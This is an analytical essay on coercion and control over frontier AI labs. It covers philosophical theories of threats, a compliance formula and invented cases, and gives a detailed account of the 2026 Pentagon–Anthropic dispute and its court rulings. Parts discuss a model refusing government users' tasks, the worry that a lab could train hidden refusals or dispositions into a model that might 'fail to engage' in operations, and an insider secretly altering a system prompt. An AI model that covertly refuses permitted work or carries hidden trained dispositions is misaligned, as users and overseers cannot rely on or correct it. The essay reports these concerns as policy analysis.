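# Intimidation and coercion in the competition to control frontier AI systems

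## What can be controlled in a frontier AI system, and when does pressure become coercion?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the software and hardware that run them. A handful of companies, usually called labs, build them. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments, businesses and private people rely on these systems for a growing share of their work, so influence over how a system behaves or who may use it is very valuable. Some people get that influence by paying for it, taking a job or winning a vote. Others try threats, lawsuits, supply cut-offs, theft or violence. Telling these methods apart requires some idea of which parts of a system a person can control and what separates coercion from ordinary pressure.

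### The parts of a system

Nobody holds a frontier AI system as a single object. It has parts, and the parts have different holders.

| Part | Who holds it | What holding it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers a model learns in training | The lab, and any cloud company that runs the model for it | Copying the model, running it without the lab's consent, training it further |
| Compute: the chips and data centres | Labs and cloud companies own or rent it; chip makers supply it; states license exports | Starting, slowing or stopping training and service |
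| Training process: the data, code and rewards that shape a model | Research and engineering staff, under the lab's management | Deciding what the model will do and refuse, including any hidden disposition to serve one person |
| System prompt: standing instructions that a model receives before any user speaks to it | The operator, meaning the lab for its own app and a customer for a product built on the model | Changing behaviour in that product at once, without retraining |
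| Staff's know-how | Employees | Building the next model and repairing the present one |
| Corporate votes | Shareholders, founders and directors; at some labs a non-profit or a trust | Choosing directors and, through them, the chief executive; approving a sale or merger |
| Terms of use | The lab's management writes them; large customers negotiate their own | Saying who may use the model and for what; suspending those who break the terms |

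Control of one part seldom brings control of the rest. Someone who has the weights but no compute can't run the model. Someone who has both but lacks staff who understand the model can run it, but it will fall behind as rivals train better ones. An operator who rewrites a system prompt can change what every user of a product sees that same day, though the model's training limits what instructions can achieve. Votes legally outrank the other parts, because a board that can replace the chief executive can give orders about everything else through the successor. But a board that wins a vote may still gain little if its engineers leave.

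### Threats, offers and the baseline

Modern philosophical work on coercion mostly starts from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the condensed version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, a person P coerces a person Q when six conditions hold:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some act A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less attractive to Q than leaving it undone.
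4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

A demand to hand something over also fits the scheme, since A can be the act of keeping it. The fifth condition requires the threat to succeed, so if a lab defies a threat and takes the punishment, Nozick would call it only an attempt. Most philosophers agree with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who disagree prefer to focus on what the coercer does, because whether a threat succeeds may depend on the target's mood at the time. For the study of labs, "attempted coercion" is an adequate term for the failures, which deserve as much attention as the successes.

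The third condition is harder to apply because an ordinary offer has the same form as a threat. A buyer who will pay only in return for a licence also attaches a consequence to refusal. The encyclopedia's example is "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. One can tell a threat from an offer by comparing the outcome the target likes less with a baseline, the situation the target would be in without the proposal. The robber is making a threat because the harm would leave his victim worse off than the baseline, in which she normally keeps her money and goes unharmed. The company is making an offer because a patient who doesn't pay goes without the drug, as she would have done anyway.

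Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He used an example to show that the two can differ. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes one day to spare him the next beating if he performs some act. The proposal is an offer relative to what the slave can predict, because it improves on that, but a threat relative to what he is owed. In *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener calls these the statistical and moral baselines.

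Nozick solved this by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers not to be beaten at all. Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preferences decide every case. But people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a utility that cuts off customers who don't pay would be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer's answer, in a 1987 book, has had more influence. He held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means that it would violate her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice except to give in.

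Some philosophers define coercion without a moral test. They argue that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces someone as much as a robber does, and political philosophers commonly call state force coercion whether or not it is justified. Wertheimer's approach is hard to reconcile with that usage. But the statistical baseline can make a worse offer count as a threat, which is a serious weakness in a young industry where prices, contracts and capabilities change every few months. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant's customers are worse off than they expected to be, but he has made them a poorer offer without threatening anyone.

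Entitlement is therefore the better test for disputes over labs. Under this test, coercion means getting someone to act by threatening that, if they refuse, they will be left worse off than they are entitled to be. The drawback is that judging whether coercion occurred often requires first settling what someone is entitled to under contracts, statutes and sometimes morality. A lawful order to a lab under a valid statute is not coercion in this sense, however unwelcome, but an official who threatens a penalty that the law does not allow is coercing the lab. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on its model Claude is difficult because a government is both a customer, who may walk away, and a sovereign, who may punish only within the law.

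David Zimmerman complicated the entitlement test by arguing that offers can coerce too, when the person making the offer is actively keeping the recipient from something better. His example is an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute islander while preventing anyone from building a boat. The Stanford Encyclopedia's reply is that the coercion lies in blocking the boats, and that the dispute may be largely verbal. That seems right, so anyone judging an offer to a lab should ask what the bidder has done to the lab's alternatives.

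The other complication is blackmail. A person may have the right to report a crime to the police, but Kiener explains that some philosophers think it illegitimate to threaten to report a criminal unless he enrols in a clinical trial. On this view, the report is permissible on its own, and the fault lies in tying it to an unrelated demand. Much of the leverage over a lab comes from similar rights, such as the right to end a contract, sue, publish or complain to a regulator.

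### Hard bargaining, seizure and other neighbours

Hard bargaining is pressure that stays within each side's rights, as when a cloud company refuses to renew a lab's contract at the old price. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that hard bargaining and extortion have an equivalent payoff structure, since in both cases the parties haggle over an amount that leaves each better off than the worst outcome. Telling them apart therefore requires knowing what the lab was entitled to before the haggling began.

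The economist Thomas Schelling built his account of military threats on the difference between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he argues that force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. (Philosophers who count physical force as a type of coercion would draw the line elsewhere.) His distinction divides the parts of an AI system fairly neatly. A thief can copy weights and soldiers can occupy a data centre without anyone's agreement, but nobody can seize what an engineer knows. A state that wants the next model as well as the present one needs people who will go on working, so it has to hire, persuade or frighten them.

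One act can also be both coercion and theft. Schelling observed that the bombs that fell on London in 1940 were pure violence to the people under them, while to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency because they made workers late. Similarly, a gang that threatens an engineer's family until he copies the weights has coerced the engineer but stolen from the lab, which received no threat and made no choice.

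Intimidation is conduct that makes people afraid to act or speak, with or without a stated demand. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling rejected the word for his purposes because it is "insufficiently focused on the particular behavior desired", but it is useful here because it covers conduct that comes with no specific demand. For example, a researcher who is anonymously sent a photograph of her front door may decide not to testify, even if the sender never tells her what to do.

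Retaliation is harm done to someone because they refused, spoke out or reported wrongdoing. It comes too late to change what that person did, but it can affect what others do next. Schelling says reprisals "cannot undo the deed" but reduce the incentive to repeat it. A company that ruins one whistleblower has probably discouraged others from coming forward, whatever its motive was.

Insider misuse is the use of authorised access for a purpose the lab has not authorised. An insider here is anyone with such access, from an intern to the chief executive. Insider misuse does not require coercion, since an engineer can alter a model for his own ends without threatening anyone or needing anyone to give in.

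### Why a threat needs a promise

A threat's effect depends on what the target believes. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst of nuclear strategy, explained this in a 1959 lecture, which the RAND Corporation reprinted as Ellsberg (1968), *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. In his game, the victim either resists or complies, and the threatener either accepts the result or punishes the victim. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so the victim has a reason to doubt that it will happen. The threatener therefore has to make the threat plausible enough for the victim to comply.

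Schelling added that a threat is meant to give its target a choice, which it cannot do if the harm will come regardless. "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also believes that he will not be shot for standing still. This unspoken assurance has to be as credible as the threat, and people who make threats tend to neglect it.

How hard it is to assure a target that it will be spared if it complies depends on the demand. Deterrence aims to keep the target from starting something, so the target complies by doing nothing, and each day without punishment confirms the promise. Schelling coined the word compellence for threats that demand action. The target must then give something up before it learns whether the promise was honest, and it has to wonder whether more demands will follow. A compellent threat also needs a deadline that leaves enough time to comply but not so much that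 the target can ignore it. Nearly everything a coercer might want from a lab is compellent, such as handing over the weights, changing the terms of use, or voting for a merger. Weights are an extreme case, because a lab that has surrendered a copy cannot take it back if the coercer breaks its word.

Some simple arithmetic joins the two halves. Let *C* be the cost of complying and *H* the harm that the coercer threatens. Let *p* be the chance that the harm comes after a refusal, and *q* the chance that it comes even after compliance. A target that refuses expects to lose *pH*. One that complies loses *C* for certain and still expects to lose *qH*. Complying is the cheaper course when *C* + *qH* is less than *pH*, or, rearranged:

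*C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*

A more credible threat raises *p*, and a more credible assurance lowers *q*. If *p* and *q* are equal, the victim has no reason to give up anything, however terrible *H* may be. Schelling describes a victim in this position, who may be stunned by the prospect of certain death but has no choice to make. If the threat and the assurance are both certain, the rule becomes *C* < *H*, which is close to Schelling's remark that coercion is possible only where complying is less bad for the victim than the pain.

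Suppose a compute supplier demands a copy of a lab's weights and threatens to cut the lab off in the middle of a training run. In this invented example, the cut-off would cost the lab $200 million, and handing over the weights would cost it $60 million in lost business. The lab puts the chance of a cut-off at 50% if it refuses and 10% if it complies. Its expected loss is $100 million if it refuses (0.5 × $200 million) and $80 million if it complies ($60 million + 0.1 × $200 million), so it does better by complying.

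Small changes reverse the answer. If the supplier has a record of breaking its word, and *q* is 30%, the right-hand side falls to $40 million and the lab should refuse. The right-hand side also falls to $40 million if a second supplier halves the harm, or if a court injunction lowers *p* to 30% while *q* stays at 10%. The lab should also refuse if it thinks there is an even chance that the supplier, having succeeded once, will return with an equally expensive demand that the lab would also meet. That adds $30 million to the expected loss from complying, bringing it to $110 million, which is more than the $100 million the lab expects to lose by refusing.

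The rule is crude. It assumes that the target cares only about average losses and can estimate the odds, which frightened people often can't. More seriously, *C* and *H* count only the target's own losses. A lab may lose little by accepting a change that endangers the public, because the public bears most of the damage. Similarly, an engineer threatened with violence faces an enormous *H*, while the harm from leaking a file falls mainly on the employer, so a coercer who can choose a target will often do better with the engineer. Nor is a target excused just because complying leaves it better off. On Wertheimer's theory, as Kiener presents it, the victim must also be morally entitled to surrender. A threat to trample someone's flowers, for example, would not entitle him to kill.

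### Four invented cases

Suppose a bank tells a lab that it will move to a rival unless the lab drops a clause from its terms of use. This is hard bargaining, not coercion, because the lab isn't entitled to the bank's money after their contract ends. It is still hard bargaining if the lab panics and gives in. It looks like a threat only when judged on a statistical baseline, meaning against what the lab would normally expect, since the loss may be large and the lab may have counted on the renewal. The bank's demand would become coercion if it also threatened to spread a false story about a data leak, because the lab is entitled not to be defamed.

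Suppose a cloud company slows and then stops a lab's access to chips, and signals that service will return when the lab's directors approve a merger. If the contract has two years to run, the lab is losing something it is owed, so this is coercion, or attempted coercion if the directors hold out. If the contract lets the supplier leave at will, there is no threat under the strict entitlement test. There might still be one under the blackmail argument, because the supplier has tied a permissible act to a demand unrelated to supplying chips. It also matters, as Zimmerman's question suggests, whether the supplier first bought up the capacity that the lab could have used instead.

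Withholding supplies is an old method of coercion. In June 1945, after French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, President Truman stopped their supplies until they withdrew. Schelling compares such pressure to a landlord turning off the water and electricity instead of throwing the tenant out. Each day of it does little harm, no single moment calls for a fight, and the victim seems to be the one who decides when it ends.

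A lab may sue a researcher over a damaging report if it has an honest claim, and a researcher who lied is not entitled to escape the consequences. But a lab may also sue knowing that its claim is hopeless, in order to burden the researcher with legal bills. If it offers to drop the case once the report is taken down, the suit is coercive. The bills mount until the researcher complies, as in Schelling's compellence, and a court-enforceable settlement assures the researcher that complying will end the case, an assurance ordinary blackmailers struggle to give. If the lab demands nothing, the suit is retaliation for the report and probably also intimidation of other critics. Honest and abusive suits can begin with much the same papers, so outsiders must judge by the merits of the claim, the terms of any settlement offer and any evidence of motive.

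**An executive who orders a secret change.** The chief executive of a lab tells an engineer to alter the system prompt so that the model praises his other companies, and to keep the change from the board. Under Nozick's scheme, this does not coerce the lab, because the second condition requires a communicated claim and nobody has communicated one to the board. It is insider misuse. The executive's seniority does not authorise the change, because he may direct the product only on the company's behalf, and his wish to hide the change from the board he answers to is good evidence that he is acting for himself.

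Whether the engineer was coerced depends on how he got her to make the change. If she made it gladly, they both misused their access, but nobody was coerced. If he said she would lose her job unless she made it, she may have been coerced. Kiener contrasts an employer who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" with one who uses the same threat to demand sex. Defenders of the moral baseline call only the second coercive. Deceiving the board is not part of an engineer's duties, so threatening to dismiss her for refusing is like the second employer's threat, even if her contract lets the lab dismiss her without giving a reason.

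## What happened when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic remove two limits on military use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded it from defence work under two procurement laws. The company challenged each decision in a different court, and by the end of September it had won in California and lost in Washington.

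Most of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from the California case. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither side disputes her account, except on a few points she marks.

### The contract and the two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the military began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

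Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. The military could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. But Anthropic's usage policy always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic could rely only on the contract to uphold these two limits, because it couldn't see how the military used Claude or block a use once a model was running on military systems.

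In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would then have required an exception to department policy.

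Anthropic did not want Claude to run lethal weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. According to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*, Trump administration officials replied that such surveillance is already illegal, that the Pentagon follows the law, and that the military was asking only for a licence to use Claude for lawful purposes.

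The clause mattered to Anthropic mainly because the two sides disagreed about what counted as illegal surveillance. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which relays reporting by the New York Times and the Atlantic, describes a dispute over data that companies sell openly, such as people's locations and browsing histories. In its account, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wanted permission to collect and process such data on Americans, which the Pentagon considered lawful and Anthropic considered mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused Anthropic's offer to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in return for a binding promise to leave the commercial data alone.

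### Two threats and a deadline

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the Pentagon. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

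Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from partnering with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the military to use and indispensable to it. Hegseth later dropped the Defense Production Act threat, according to The Decoder.

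The Pentagon sent what it called its best and final offer on Wednesday night. An Anthropic spokesperson told CBS News that the new wording would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. On Thursday Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and he offered to help move the military to another supplier without disrupting its operations. The Decoder reports that by Friday morning Hegseth's team was ready to strike out loose phrases such as "as appropriate", but that the question of commercial data was still unresolved.

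President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday he posted an order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

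On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under both procurement laws, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March. According to The Decoder, no American company had received the designation before.

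### How the two laws differ

Congress passed the law now known as Section 3252 of title 10 in 2010, when it was worried that foreign suppliers might plant malicious code in military systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the defence secretary exclude a supplier if doing so is necessary for national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Challenges under them also go to different courts.

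| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
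| Outcome for Anthropic | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Section 4713 gives a company 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to split its case. It challenged the Section 4713 designation in that court, and in California it challenged the Section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

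### The California ruling

Judge Lin suspended the posted orders and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her main finding was that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In the federal courts of the western states, a plaintiff who alleges this kind of retaliation has to show three things:

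1. The plaintiff engaged in activity that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

The government must then show that it would have acted the same way without any wish to retaliate, not just that it could lawfully have done so.

The government argued that contract negotiation is not protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed. Anthropic had been arguing publicly about how far the state should go in using AI, and the Supreme Court has held that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. The government did not contest the second element, so most of the dispute was about motive.

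Much of the evidence about the officials' motives came from their own writing. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". A four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, contained the entire rationale for the Section 3252 designation. Michael wrote that the company's risk level had risen partly because it was using the talks for public relations and had become increasingly hostile "through the press". The timing also counted against the government, because Hegseth had announced the decision one business day before Michael wrote the reasons for it.

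Judge Lin held that the government could not show it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused silently. Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while officials cleared it for secret work and praised Claude. She also relied on a filing in which the department's lawyers said they feared secret tampering regardless of what the contract allowed. She read this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

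That last inference seems weak. Hegseth tied his threat to the clause and made it two days before Amodei publicly refused, so a company that refused privately would probably have faced some penalty too. The breadth of the penalties is better evidence of retaliation. A department worried about the software in its weapons has no evident reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude, or a defence contractor from using it on civilian work.

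Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a buyer. In those cases they use a test from *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court case, which weighs the speaker's rights against the government's need to run its own operations. Judge Lin declined to apply the test, reasoning that a government that orders private companies to shun another company is using its sovereign power rather than making a purchasing decision. She added that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*, because the measures went far beyond any risk the government had identified.

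The designation also did not meet the requirements of Section 3252 itself. Judge Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. Michael's memorandum had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. On 17 March Michael declared to the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and wrote only about the risk from future updates.

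The Pentagon also made procedural errors. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that his department had considered any. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract. Anthropic had no chance to see or answer the factual case against it before the penalties took effect, which violated its Fifth Amendment right to due process.

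Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers as president. Her ruling also did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Earlier in the case, the government had conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company.

### The government's case

A military has to plan around its equipment. If a weapon or an intelligence system depends on Claude, and Claude declines a task during an operation, people may die even if the supplier's reasons were sincere. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. He said operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company".

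Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more narrowly that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But on his view, a commander who doesn't know whether a tool will work has a problem whatever Anthropic's motives are.

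Officials also pointed to three incidents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. In a remark to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

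Anthropic had an answer to at least two of them. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the company worked with officials to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude in the operation. The alleged remark about calling in real time is more troubling, because a commander may not have time for a phone call. But Michael described it as part of an offer to allow exceptions, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

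The government's most durable argument is that a supplier could train a future version of a model to refuse certain tasks, and the buyer's tests might miss it, because nobody can read a model's weights and be sure what it will do in every situation. Anthropic can't reach a model after it is deployed, but that doesn't remove this risk, because the change would already be there on delivery. However, the same is true of every lab. The government said it could no longer trust Anthropic in particular, but it had no evidence that the company had ever tampered with a model or planned to.

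Anthropic replied that a buyer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon switch, and Judge Lin agreed that it was free to switch. The government answered that cancelling its own contracts would leave Claude inside products that other contractors sell to the military. This is a fair point and could justify removing Claude from those products. But Judge Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

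### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were more receptive to the government. On 8 April a panel of three refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. They acknowledged that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly. At the argument on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

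On 25 September those two judges upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to decline certain tasks is a way to "manipulate" its design and operation, and that Section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the nearby references to sabotage and malicious conduct showed that Congress meant hostile acts. According to the National Law Review's summary of the opinion, the majority held that "manipulate" often describes innocent conduct, and that the law covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons.

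MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority cited as evidence restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had shown it was willing and able to build its contractual limits into the model, so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

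This is compatible with much of what Judge Lin found. She considered a claim the government abandoned, that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and applied a statute that requires an adversary. The D.C. Circuit majority focused on training, which Anthropic does control, and applied a statute that covers any person. The courts could therefore reach opposite results on the two designations without either misreading the statute it applied.

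The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech and due process. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that reading, because Anthropic could have met its terms without giving up that advocacy. Michael's complaints about the press support Judge Lin's reading. The majority was also reviewing only an exclusion from defence procurement, which a contract dispute explains much more easily than the government-wide ban before Judge Lin.

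On due process, the majority was satisfied that the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let it contest the decision afterwards. In a later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the majority treated procedural failings as harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Judge Lin had refused to assume that, relying on *Hesai*. In that case, the D.C. Circuit itself had ruled in August that the government should have heard from a company before labelling it a Chinese military company, and had declined to presume that a chance to respond would have changed nothing.

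Hegseth had announced that his decision was final, so nothing Anthropic said may well have changed his mind. But if that made the lack of a hearing harmless, officials who had already made up their minds would have the least reason to hold one, even though they are the ones who most need to hear the other side.

Henderson thought the majority had read the statute far too broadly. In her view, Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned, MeriTalk reports, that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now give the secretary what he wants or risk being labeled "a national security threat".

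Her objection is especially strong for AI, because labs routinely train general-purpose models to refuse some requests. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation whatever the motive, every lab that sells to the military manipulates its product in the statutory sense. The remaining protection is that the secretary must find the risk serious and exclusion necessary, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed those findings deferentially. The statute's text partly supports the majority, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010.

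### Was it coercion, and why did Anthropic refuse?

Under the entitlement test, the Pentagon's threat to take its business elsewhere was hard bargaining, because Anthropic had no right to that business. The threat to cut Anthropic off from everyone affiliated with the department was attempted coercion, because Anthropic was entitled to trade with willing private companies. The government has conceded that it had no statutory authority to forbid such trade.

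Exclusion from defence contracts is harder to judge. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the law allows it, and threatening it was lawful pressure. Even then, the threat partly raises the blackmail problem, because Hegseth used a power meant for protecting systems to extract a contract term. He could reply that the term and the danger were connected, since a company that accepts all lawful uses has less reason to train refusals into its model. His lawyers weakened that reply when they told Judge Lin that the department would worry about tampering whatever the contract said.

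Exclusion threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than the loss of the $200 million agreement. The full $200 million, spread over two years, was about 1.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate of about $14 billion in February 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic reopens talks with US Pentagon after feud over AI safety* put the run rate at almost $20 billion by early March. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", though it had reason to give a high estimate. The government pointed to reports of the company's growth in the spring, but Judge Lin had suspended most of the measures by then.

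Suppose a company stood to lose only the $200 million contract, and was certain that the Pentagon would carry out the threat and that signing would prevent it. Even then, by the compliance rule, *C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*, it should have given in only if the two limits were worth less than $200 million to it. If the potential loss, *H*, was instead $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" can mean, and complying lowered the chance of that loss by 50 percentage points, the threshold would be $1 billion, five times as high.

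Anthropic still refused, which the rule could explain in several ways. The company said that abandoning the limits would erode the purpose it was founded for, so *C* may have been very high. It could also expect the courts to reduce the harm, as Judge Lin did within a month. Hegseth's assurance was also poor, because he never explained what would stop him from making another demand. The threat to use the Defense Production Act added little pressure, because carrying it out would mainly have removed the same limits that Anthropic would lose by complying.

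### What each side gained and lost

Anthropic didn't accept the Pentagon's clause, but the Pentagon found another supplier. In the week of the break, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon could deploy OpenAI's models on a classified network, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was working with the department to add guardrails on surveillance, according to Business Standard. The Decoder reports that this deal was already in preparation while Anthropic was negotiating. In an internal memo that the news site The Information attributed to Amodei, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. Other labs that have signed Pentagon contracts since 9 January have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause too, unless the department made exceptions to Hegseth's order.

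Anthropic kept its limits and, because of the California ruling, its right to work with civilian agencies and to sell to defence contractors for non-military purposes. But it lost its place in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon. Beyond the Pentagon, one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

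Officials kept dealing with Anthropic where they wanted its technology. In April the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Judge Lin cited press reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Liberal.gr's *Τραμπ*, a Greek report relaying Quartz and CNBC, reports that Trump said the same month that a Pentagon deal with Anthropic was possible, though OpenAI had already filled Anthropic's role. It also reports that the military used Claude in operations in Iran despite the dispute.

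Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. A lab that receives the same demand today knows that Hegseth carried out his threat and that an appeals court upheld part of it, so it should assign a higher *p* than Anthropic could have in February.

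On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that it overlooked plain evidence of retaliation. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Section 4713 designation stands unless the court rehears the case and changes the result. The government has also appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. At both sides' request, that court paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

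## Could a state seize a frontier lab, and what would it get?

Hegseth dropped his threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so the dispute produced no ruling on what the Act can make a lab do. A government could go further and seize a lab, taking its property or the whole company without the owners' consent. The law determines whether a government may do this, but what it would get depends mostly on whether the staff resign.

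### The powers in the Defense Production Act

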